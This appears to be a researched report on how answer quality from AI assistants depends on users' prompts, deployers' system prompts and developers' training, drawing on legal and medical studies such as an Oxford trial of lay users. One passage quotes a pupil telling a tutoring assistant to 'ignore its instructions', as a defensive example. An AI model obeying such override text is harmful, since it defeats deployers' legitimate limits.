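# Who should bear responsibility for eliciting good answers from AI systems

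## What does getting a good answer require, and who can supply it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language. People ask them questions they would once have taken to a search engine, a friend or a professional, including questions about illness, law and money. The quality of the answer depends partly on the assistant and partly on what the person types. One person can get a correct, usable answer while another with the same problem and the same assistant gets a vague or wrong one.

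A *prompt* is what a user types or says to the system, including both the facts and the question. *Elicitation* is the work of getting the best answer a system can give, whether the user or the system does it. People disagree about who should do this work. Users could learn to write better prompts, or companies could build assistants that require less skill to use.

### From prompt to answer

The part of an assistant that produces text is a *language model*. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing so that it can calculate which words are likely to follow any stretch of text. When a prompt arrives, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model calculates the likely next tokens, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The software picks partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different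 answers. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompting methods for ordinary users, points out that slight rewording can also change the answer.

Wording matters because a model calculates its answer from every token in the prompt. "Tenancy deposit dispute" looks like the start of a housing adviser's guide and "my landlord is a thief" looks like the start of an angry forum thread, so different text tends to follow each. Developers train their models further to answer both helpfully, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

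Facts matter for a simpler reason, which is that the model has only the text it is given to go on. If a tenant leaves out where the flat is, the model will tend to produce an answer that fits some typical flat. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely has the user's full situation. Memory features and web search give the model more text to work from, but neither can retrieve a lease that the tenant has only on paper.

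The user's prompt is rarely the only text a model receives. The *developer*, which builds the model, and the *deployer*, which offers it to the public in a product or service, can each add a *system prompt*, meaning standing instructions that users usually do not see. One company may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses "developer" for a customer who builds on its models, which this report calls a deployer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses "operator" for the same role.

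Many of these instructions are mundane. Lawfare quotes one for Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to leave out bullet points when a user asks for none. Others limit what a user can get. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of its intentions for the model, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. They want Claude to comply because a legitimate business reason is plausible. Clever prompting is not supposed to get round such an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a deployer sets up a maths tutor that gives only hints. When a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the ideal reply is another hint.

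### The chain from question to action

Suppose a tenant, Marta, has moved out of her flat, and her landlord is keeping most of her deposit to pay for repainting. A tenants' charity runs an assistant on its website, using a model that a technology company developed. Marta is the user, the charity is the deployer and the company is the developer. She types, "My landlord kept my deposit. Can I get it back?" Seven things have to go right for Marta to get her money back, and each of the three parties could do something about every one.

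| Link | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing there is something to ask | Wonder whether the deduction is allowed | Reach people who are about to move out | Train the model to raise the deposit when somebody wants help with a moving-out letter |
| Supplying the facts | Give the place, the dates and the terms of the lease | Put those questions on a form before the chat opens | Train the model to ask for missing facts |
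| Phrasing the request | Ask what to do next, and by when | Show sample questions | Train the model on clumsy and everyday wording |
| The model's reading of it | Correct a wrong assumption, if it is visible | Put the region that the site serves in the system prompt | Train the model to state its assumptions |
| The answer | Ask for sources, or for plainer words | Supply current local rules and check answers against them | Reduce errors, and train the model to hold back when it lacks grounds |
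| Choosing among what it offers | Weigh the options against her own case | Offer a human adviser | Train the model to put the best next step first |
| Acting | Send the letter in time and keep proof | Provide a template and a reminder | Build tools that draft or send the letter |

Noticing a problem is an easy step to overlook, because a person who doesn't notice one never opens the chat. If Marta assumes the repainting bill is normal practice, a better model on the charity's website won't help her. Tests of assistants generally start with a question someone has already asked, so they don't measure whether people notice they have something to ask.

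*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people supply the relevant facts. Sixteen Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of real civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote from memory, as the plaintiff, to a legal assistant. Legal experts had already marked two key details in each of the 50 cases. The law students included 86.6% of these details and the others 68.1%. The lay students left out both details in 79 of their 400 messages, compared with 24 of 400 for the law students. Yet the lay messages were nearly as long (about 158 tokens on average, against 174), so advice to "write more" would probably not have helped the lay students include as many key details as the law students. They seem to have lacked a sense of which facts matter. The study is small, and people describing their own troubles may remember more than students describing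 a stranger's, or may obscure the key facts with more detail.

Phrasing overlaps with this, but it also depends on vocabulary. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research agent", a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. It compares first attempts at a question with final versions in 176 cases where the final version added something. The first attempts lacked limits of time, place or population in 45% of cases, the precise technical term in 37%, and the user's preferences about the answer in 33%. The team then removed such details from standard test questions and ran three agents on both versions. Removing the limits or the technical term usually lowered the quality of the report substantially, while removing the preferences mattered less. The citations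 held up about as well as before, so someone who checks an answer by checking its sources may not notice that it answers a different question from the one the user had.

A request can also contain a mistaken assumption. When Marta asks, "How do I make my landlord return the full deposit?", she assumes that she is owed all of it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision of its Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

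The model then has to interpret the prompt. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one possible meaning, from underspecified ones, which have a clear meaning but lack information needed to answer them. Marta's question is underspecified because anyone can tell what she wants, but nobody can answer it without knowing where she lives. Ambiguity tends to show in the wording, but nothing there signals a missing fact, and the model can assume a value that Marta never sees.

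The companies' published guidance suits ambiguous questions better than questions like Marta's. OpenAI's 2024 draft told models to ask clarifying questions when a request is "markedly unclear", and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Marta's question is neither markedly unclear nor ambiguous, so a model could follow both rules and still guess her region.

Models do guess when facts are missing. Zhang and colleagues gave the incomplete messages from their legal study to three models, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. The models told the user outright that information was missing only 4% to 7% of the time, and went straight to predicting the verdict 34% to 41% of the time. In about another third of replies, they discussed how the advice would vary with the missing facts, which is a decent response. In a larger test with ten mostly newer models, the team added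 an instruction to ask when something essential was absent. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.43 for agreement with the courts' actual rulings when it predicted from incomplete facts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It scored 0.52 after up to three rounds of questions to a simulated client, and 0.65 with the full facts from the start. Asking therefore recovered less than half of the agreement lost to the missing facts.

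A deployer can improve answers a great deal without changing the model. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 questions about renting in New South Wales. They added safeguards step by step: a filter for rules from the wrong place or the wrong kind of tenancy, answers drafted from selected evidence, a check of each statement against its source, and an explicit choice between answering, asking for a fact, declining and referring the person elsewhere. Two legal experts marked the responses. The share with the right basic answer rose only slightly, from 82.3% to 84.0%. The share that the experts could call trustworthy, with sound law, real support and a proper decision about whether to answer, rose from 58.7% to 82.3%, and serious failures fell from 20.7% to 5.7%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that test questions are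 tidier than the stories renters tell, but a charity with a competent contractor could build most of these safeguards.

It is clear what a sound answer looks like when a fact is missing. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant without heating who doesn't say where they live. A bad answer states one general deadline for filing a claim, while a good one explains that deadlines and remedies depend on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum.

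The last two links depend mostly on Marta. The assistant might suggest a letter to the landlord, a dispute scheme and a court claim, and she might choose the wrong one, or choose the right one and put it off. None of these legal studies followed real people that far. From here on, *reliability* therefore means how consistently people who use a system end up with correct, usable answers. A system's score when tested alone is not enough to establish this.

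### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose that the assistant gives Marta a deadline from another region. She files late and loses her claim. Who was responsible?

Several parties *caused* the loss. Marta left out the region, the charity's system prompt did not supply it, and the developer's model filled in a region without flagging it. If any one of these had gone differently, she would probably have filed in time.

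The charity could have prevented it with one line in the system prompt, and the developer could have prevented it with more effort by training the model to ask. Marta could have typed the name of her town in a second, but only if she had known that it mattered, which takes some knowledge of housing law.

A *duty to prevent* it depends on the role each party has taken on. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) defines role-responsibility as the tasks and the moral and legal duties that attach to a role, and argues that AI systems can have tasks but no duties, because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents. Saying "the assistant should have asked" therefore assigns no duty until somebody names the organisation that should have made it ask, and often nobody has. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with safety-critical AI, lists unassigned, duplicated and uncommunicated duties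 among the ways roles fail. In Marta's case, the developer may expect deployers to state the region, while the charity expects a good model to ask for it.

It also matters who a duty is owed to. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, treats responsibility as a relationship between parties. The charity invited Marta to rely on its advice, while the developer may have dealings only with the charity.

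Finally, being *liable afterwards* means having to pay compensation or face some other legal sanction. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats having caused the harm as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* holds that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the cause. The second view fits the law better, since an employer can be liable for an employee's mistake. If a careless employee had deleted the region from the system prompt, the charity might have to compensate Marta even though its managers did nothing wrong. It is also possible that nobody is liable, in which case she bears the loss.

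Companies tend not to distinguish these meanings in their statements. Askell and Carlsmith describe Anthropic as "ultimately responsible for Claude", and say that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they accept Anthropic's policies. The second statement describes a duty, but the first could have almost any of the four meanings, and Marta could not work out from either whom to sue.

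### Better users or better systems

One way to get better answers is for schools, charities, health services or AI companies to teach people which facts to give, how to ask and when to follow up. This *prompting skill* would carry over from one assistant to the next. The other way is to build systems that ask for missing information, show what they have assumed and suggest a next step. Such systems could help people who will never take a course.

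Both are difficult because the necessary knowledge is split between Marta and the model. Marta has the facts but may not know which of them matter, while the model's training may cover which facts matter but doesn't include hers. If the law students' advantage is a guide, teaching has to give her some of the subject as well as some technique. A system has to ask the right question, and a wrong one can do harm. When Zhang and colleagues had three leading models ask questions that missed the decisive facts, the models' predictions were worse than with no questions.

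Health advice is the main test case for choosing between these answers because researchers have studied people without expertise most closely there, including in an Oxford trial that gave ordinary users AI assistants. Health services also have decades of experience with health literacy programmes, which show who benefits when people are taught. The problem is also similar to Marta's. In one example from OpenAI's 2024 draft, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong, without mentioning medicines, other illnesses or how often it happens. The draft classes a one-line diagnosis as the poor reply. The better reply gives the typical explanation, lists other causes, and explains when to see a doctor.

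## Where do answers go wrong when non-experts ask?

None of the legal studies followed people as far as a decision, but a medical one did. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave British adults an invented medical case and an AI assistant, then asked them what was wrong and what they would do about it. When the researchers typed in the whole case, the large language models (LLMs) named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in barely a third of cases, and did worse than people who used a search engine or other resources they had at home.

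### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten short cases about common conditions, ranging from a cold and hay fever to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each case gave the symptoms, some facts about the patient's life and a medical history. Some details were irrelevant, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

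The three doctors revised the cases until they all agreed on the right *disposition*, or course of action. Participants could choose self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain each case. Their combined lists served as the answer key.

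The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 participants, who roughly matched the UK adult population, to four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), without knowing which model they had. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the site of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Each participant worked through up to two cases, and each group produced 600 responses.

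Bean and colleagues counted a disposition as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. They counted the list of conditions as correct if it contained at least one from the answer key, no matter how many wrong ones it also included.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
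| User's final answer contains one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so no more than about 48% of the control group named one. Dispositions showed no significant difference. Across all four groups, people chose the right disposition 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

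The result for dispositions, meaning what people chose to do next, probably matters more because that choice determines the care they get. The control group's lead on conditions may be partly due to the format, since a search brings up pages with illnesses named in their titles, while a chat reply can give sensible advice without naming any. But the assistants did not help people choose what to do, even though that is the main reason to offer them.

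### Two losses of similar size

GPT-4o named a correct condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full text, but in 65.7% of its conversations with users, a loss of 29 percentage points. Users' final answers contained a correct condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a further loss of at least 31 points. Roughly half the loss therefore came before the model named the condition and half came after.

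The second loss was proportionally larger. At most 53 of every 100 correct suggestions survived it, while about 69 of every 100 survived the first. If a developer eliminated only the first loss and users kept picking up correct suggestions at the same rate, the users' score would rise to about 50%, barely better than the control group's. Eliminating only the second loss would raise it to about 66%.

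Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two models did, yet its users seem to have listed the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers.

The symptoms users left out probably don't explain all 29 points of the first loss, some of which may come from what users asked. In the test without users, the researchers asked each model directly for every relevant condition. A user may have asked only whether to worry or take a painkiller, which a model can answer without naming an illness.

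The options users had to choose from help explain the second loss. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Users then named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right. If they had picked from the suggestions at random, about 34% would have been right, so their judgement added very little. This is unsurprising, since people who can tell similar conditions apart have less need of an assistant.

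*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked at this second stage separately. In March 2024, the researchers showed each of 600 adults in Germany one of 27 cases, written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then read a piece of advice and chose again. Half read an answer from ChatGPT, which the researchers had given the full case so that no symptom could be left out. The other half read a result from Ada, an app that collects symptoms through set questions.

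ChatGPT's advice made no difference, with 54.8% of choices correct before it and 54.2% after. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, so lay people can evidently use a machine's advice, at least in some forms. Accuracy may have stayed flat with ChatGPT because its advice was weak or because people ignored good advice. In separate interviews with 24 people who had used one of the two systems themselves, some criticised generic responses or found the amount of information overwhelming. Some also accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already believed.

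### Inside the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of their transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones case told Command R+ about a pain without giving its location, severity or frequency.

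In nine of the 30 conversations, then, the incomplete message was never completed. That is close to the share of all conversations, about 31%, in which the models never mentioned a relevant condition, but 30 transcripts are too few to establish that one explains the other. The true share of incomplete conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%, and the models also made mistakes unrelated to missing facts.

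In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Although all the participants were in Britain, one conversation included recommendations to call a partial American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

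In the most alarming example, two people working on the brain haemorrhage case both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. The one important difference between their messages was that only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so it should affect the answer. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light also suggests meningitis, another emergency on the doctors' list for this case, so the advice to lie down was wrong even for the less complete message.

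Users also contributed to the errors in ways other than leaving out information. Several mostly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer a model towards discussing stress. Two explained their final choices in terms better suited to a human adviser than a program, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant deliberately withheld information and then used it to test the model's suggestions, which was a reasonable way to check an adviser but left the model with fewer facts.

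Some people did well. One participant with the kidney stone case corrected Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion. This took no medical training, but the participant had to notice the mistake.

After the task, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done no better at choosing a course of action and had named fewer relevant conditions. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant works, and a company that relies on user ratings could miss the problem.

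### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often measure medical ability with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions from MedQA, a widely used collection, choosing ones that mentioned the conditions in their ten cases. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Yet for several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the related exam questions correctly while its users were right less than 20% of the time. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they did not show which cases people would find hard.

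This makes sense because whoever writes an exam question has already selected the relevant facts, put them in clinical language and supplied a short list of answers, one of which is correct. The question tests whether the model can connect a complete description to a diagnosis. It skips the steps before and after that, which is where people in the trial had trouble.

Tests that come closer to medical practice tend to produce lower scores even without a human user. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 clinical benchmarks and found that models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions but about 45% on practice-based diagnostic tasks, as cited in *MTDiag* (2026). More practical tests may still omit the user. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review of advice on where to seek care, found that none of the four LLM studies it covered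 let patients enter their own symptoms.

Simulating patients with a second model is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o each case and prompted it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words and consult the assistant before answering the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants.

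The simulated patients' scores were not only higher than people's but also failed to rank the cases by how hard people found them. A slope of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that a case ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for dispositions, depending on the model, and about zero for conditions. The simulated patients also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they chose the right disposition either all ten times or never.

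This may be because one model played every patient from the same instructions, whereas the 1,298 people had different vocabularies, worries and amounts of patience. A model told to act as if it has no medical knowledge also keeps what it learned in training, so it may still pick out the symptoms that matter when it shortens a case. The simulated client in Zhang and colleagues' legal study may have made the models' follow-up questions look more effective than they would be with real clients.

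### Cause and fault

Readers of these results disagree about whether the users or the chatbots failed. The subheading of Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the chatbots' poor results to "how volunteers prompted them". The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) concludes that chatbots "will need to get much better at asking the right questions". The University of Oxford's own announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, describes a "two-way communication breakdown", which fits the data better than either of the other explanations.

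Either side could have prevented each loss. In the case of the sudden headache, the first user could have included the word "suddenly", GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began, or a deployer could have put that question on a form before the chat opened. As for the model's suggestions, the user could have weighed them more carefully, or the model could have made fewer wrong ones and put the most dangerous possibility first. The detail missing from the user's message helped cause the bad advice, but it doesn't follow that the user was the right person to supply it.

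Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and argue that AI systems for patients will need similar skills. The comparison has limits, since a doctor can also examine the patient and has accepted a professional duty towards them. Still, it shows that it is normal for a non-expert's first message to be incomplete, and that anyone designing an assistant for the public can predict this.

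There is also a case for holding users responsible. Only they know their symptoms, some participants rescued conversations that were going wrong, and a person who asks only about stress has narrowed the question themselves. If a few minutes of instruction could fix these habits, teaching might be cheaper than redesigning a product. The Oxford trial showed where the losses occurred, but it can't settle this question because the researchers tested no remedy and varied neither the users' skill nor the assistants' behaviour.

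Comparing experienced and inexperienced users would not settle it either. Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education, fluency in English, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with LLMs, but they left the tests of these factors to a supplement and report no effects for them in the article. They assigned people to models at random, but researchers can't assign past experience, so if regular users of AI had done better, the reason might have been their practice, their schooling or their confidence with written English.

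### How far the results carry

The participants were not ill. They were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms someone else had written, so some may have put in less effort than a worried patient would. Fear and pain could make a real patient more thorough or less coherent, and we can't tell which from the trial. But short exchanges are common outside the laboratory too. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, with about 25,000 user messages in total, an average of little more than two per conversation.

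Following real patients is possible but slow. *More than Decision Support* (2026) reports a four-week study of people in China who had an active health concern and several upcoming appointments. The study began with 42 participants and ended with 25, whose average age was 25 and who had all used LLMs for their health before. Real cases also don't come with known correct answers, so researchers can't easily count wrong decisions, and invented cases remain the practical way to do so.

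The ten Oxford cases covered common conditions, and Bean and colleagues caution that rarer ones might give different results. The control group could use the NHS website, a free and trusted source, so assistants might compare better in a country without such a source. The researchers connected to the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so participants did not use ChatGPT or any other consumer product with its own system prompt and features.

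The study's most obvious weakness is its age, since its data date from August to October 2024 and models have improved greatly since then. An OpenAI spokesperson made this point in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The spokesperson added that the company had phased out the tested model and that, according to internal data, its successors made far fewer errors, including in potentially urgent situations.

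The objection is fair, but it applies more to dispositions than to conditions. GPT-4o alone named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so better medical knowledge could add about five points at most. The other 60 points were lost in the conversation between the model and the user. A newer model could recover them only by handling that conversation better, for instance by asking about missing symptoms or making fewer and better suggestions. Dispositions had more room for improvement, since GPT-4o alone got about a third of them wrong.

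Newer models tested on their own have had mixed results on that second task. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances of each to obtain 960 responses. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of its responses to emergencies, the care it recommended was not urgent enough. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives in the description played the symptoms down.

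OpenAI replied, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), that this test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. That may well be true, but it is also a reason to test with people, since the Oxford results suggest that real use can turn out much worse than a test without users.

Few trials have done so since. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* (Simmich, 2025) compared Microsoft's Copilot with Google search. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 97 adults in Queensland used one or the other to find health services and benefits for people in invented scenarios. Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot's users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks: naming the government service that handles applications for aged care (84% against 58%) and listing the conditions for a travel allowance. Copilot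 may have done at least as well as Google because the tasks involved looking up information, not weighing symptoms. Participants used a free version, and paid tools had scored substantially higher when the research team tried them beforehand.

No published trial appears to have measured the decisions lay people make with an ordinary assistant from late 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed. The closest large study is *SymptomAI* (2026), in which 13,917 people described symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant, but it measured the accuracy of the assistant's diagnoses, not the users' decisions.

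A Chinese trial could provide part of the answer. According to its registry record, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), 6,360 lay people each read one of 48 cases, gave a diagnosis and a care decision, then revised both with the help of either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial ended in July 2025, but the record contains no results. The DeepSeek group may have a larger share of careful participants, because the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek but only those who took under three with a search engine.

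A second trial, planned by Capital Medical University in Beijing, is closer to a repeat of the Oxford trial. Participants will use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI, and some will first get a three-minute lesson, according to *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry. The researchers will score conditions and dispositions much as Bean and colleagues did. Recruitment had not begun as of June 2026.

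## Do some people get worse answers than others?

The Oxford trial measured averages, which can hide large differences between people. One person may get a worse answer than another because their prompt gives less information, for example by listing fewer symptoms, using vaguer words or leaving out test results. But two people who ask the same question may also get answers of different quality because the system responds to clues about who is asking.

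Suppose two people ask an assistant about black stools, and only one mentions taking ibuprofen every day. That person should get a better answer, because daily ibuprofen use points to a bleeding ulcer. But if both mention the ibuprofen, and one also mentions leaving school at 14 and gets a vaguer answer, the system is at fault. A lesson in prompting could help someone who forgot to mention the ibuprofen, but it could do little for someone who left school early except teach them to hide it.

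Wording is part of both problems. Spelling, grammar and dialect are part of what a person gives the system, but they are also clues to the person's schooling and first language, and nobody can write a message without them.

### What people put in

A few extra facts can change an AI system's advice a great deal. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* compared two versions of each scenario, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests, pulse and examination results. When staying at home was the right course, ChatGPT Health recommended it in 65.6% of responses with the findings and 4.7% without them. Its other responses told people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor or go to hospital. When the patient needed a doctor within two days, the tool was right 86.2% of the time with the findings and 67.5% without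 them.

In the emergencies, by contrast, answers were slightly less accurate with findings (43.8% right) than without (53.1%), but these figures come from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis, so they support few conclusions. Some of the gap in the milder cases may also reflect sensible caution, since a doctor without measurements would hesitate too. Prompting lessons can't remove this difference entirely, because someone who has never had the blood test has no result to type.

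For *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic analysed a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. The researchers had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the replies. They then averaged both estimates by country and by US state. The two averages had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Appel and colleagues take this to suggest that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be".

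The correlation doesn't support that conclusion because the scores measure complexity, not correctness. A mistake full of jargon scores higher than a correct answer in plain words. The subject of a conversation also pushes the scores of the prompt and the reply in the same direction, and advice on planning errands should be easier to read than advice on a database. Prompts and replies about software both averaged 13.8 years of schooling, while those about managing everyday life averaged 9.1 and 9.4.

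Claude rated the plainer, everyday conversations as successful more often (78%) than those about software (61%). Countries with more complex prompts also had lower success rates. Appel and colleagues suggest this may be because educated people attempt harder tasks.

Averages by country can also exaggerate how closely each reply follows its own prompt, because individual differences cancel out. In a later analysis, from June, Anthropic (2026) reported a correlation of 0.87 across conversations. Replies were typically about one year of schooling harder to read than the prompts. If a person writes simply, they usually need a reply at about the same level. But a simpler reply might also leave out a warning or an exception, which a reading-level score can't detect.

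Anthropic's March report on learning curves (2026) examined success, which is closer to what matters. It compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, and found that the long-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Part of the gap came from what they asked for, since it narrowed to about 3 points among conversations about the same narrowly defined task. It was about 4 points after also controlling for the model, the type of use and the country. The report's summary gives a "10% higher success rate", which is presumably the same gap in relative terms.

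People may well learn to prompt better with practice, but this evidence relies on Claude's own ratings of which conversations succeeded. Anthropic's staff compared those ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and described them as right in direction but not exact. A conversation can also look successful in a transcript when it wasn't. Many participants in the Oxford trial had a pleasant chat and then chose the wrong course of action. An experienced user who ends with "great, that works" may look more successful than a newcomer who got the same answer and closed the window.

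The long-term users had also selected themselves. Early adopters may have been more likely to be programmers or do other technical work, and people who got poor results may have quit within six months and dropped out of the data. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Its researchers could avoid them by following the same people from their first week.

### Same facts, different words

Comparing the two headache messages in the Oxford trial can't show the effect of wording alone, because only one mentioned the sudden onset. To isolate that effect, researchers have to keep the facts the same.

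*Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an experiment that tried to do this with ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers wrote prompts in both a doctor's terms and a patient's for 80 outpatients with ear, nose and throat problems and 40 published case reports. Two specialists found the answers to the patients' versions less accurate on the medical history, the symptoms and the main diagnosis. However, the models may have done worse because the lay prompts were less precise, not because they were informal. "Vertigo", for example, means a sensation of spinning, while "dizzy" can also mean faint.

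Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, looked at how well people write in English. They had a model translate requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, producing several English versions of each. Each version had a set level of skill in vocabulary, grammar, spelling and punctuation, organisation, and development of ideas. Human checkers gave a sample of 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. Zhou and colleagues then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another model graded the answers, with a clean translation of the request for reference.

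With each level up a four-level scale of skill, people got answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Someone at the bottom of one skill scale would therefore get answers scoring 0.12 to 0.42 points lower than someone at the top, and people who are weak in one skill are often weak in others. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror poor organisation and a limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is weak may therefore get back an email with some of the same weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than these higher-level qualities. This is true of the answers' style but less so of their overall quality, where spelling and punctuation had one of the two largest effects. All the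 requests were for help with writing, so the penalty for weak English could be larger or smaller for other requests, such as questions about chest pain. The grading model's scores also matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of 0.55).

A question can also lean towards the answer a person hopes for or fears. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, measured how much this matters when a model is given sound evidence. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of clinical trials and asked pairs of questions about the same treatment, such as whether it was safe and whether it was dangerous. They used a different model to record which conclusion each answer drew from the trials. Answers to oppositely framed questions agreed 72.0% of the time.

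Even when Yun and colleagues asked the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. Framing therefore added about 4 points of disagreement to the 24 points that arose with no change in the question. The framing effect is statistically solid, but for a patient who asks once, chance has a larger effect on the answer. Chance affects everyone alike, though, whereas a frightened patient will tend to phrase questions fearfully every time.

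The effect of framing was larger in longer conversations, where a simulated patient mentioned a friend's good or bad experience and some online testimonials, drew a conclusion, and then thanked the model for advice it may not have given. Yun and colleagues did not find that framing affected plain-language questions significantly more than technical ones, which is mildly reassuring for people who lack medical vocabulary.

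Press coverage of the ChatGPT Health test made framing sound far more powerful than this. Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, greatly overstated the study's finding when it wrote that the tool was "almost 12 times more likely" to downplay symptoms if the patient said a friend had suggested it was nothing serious.

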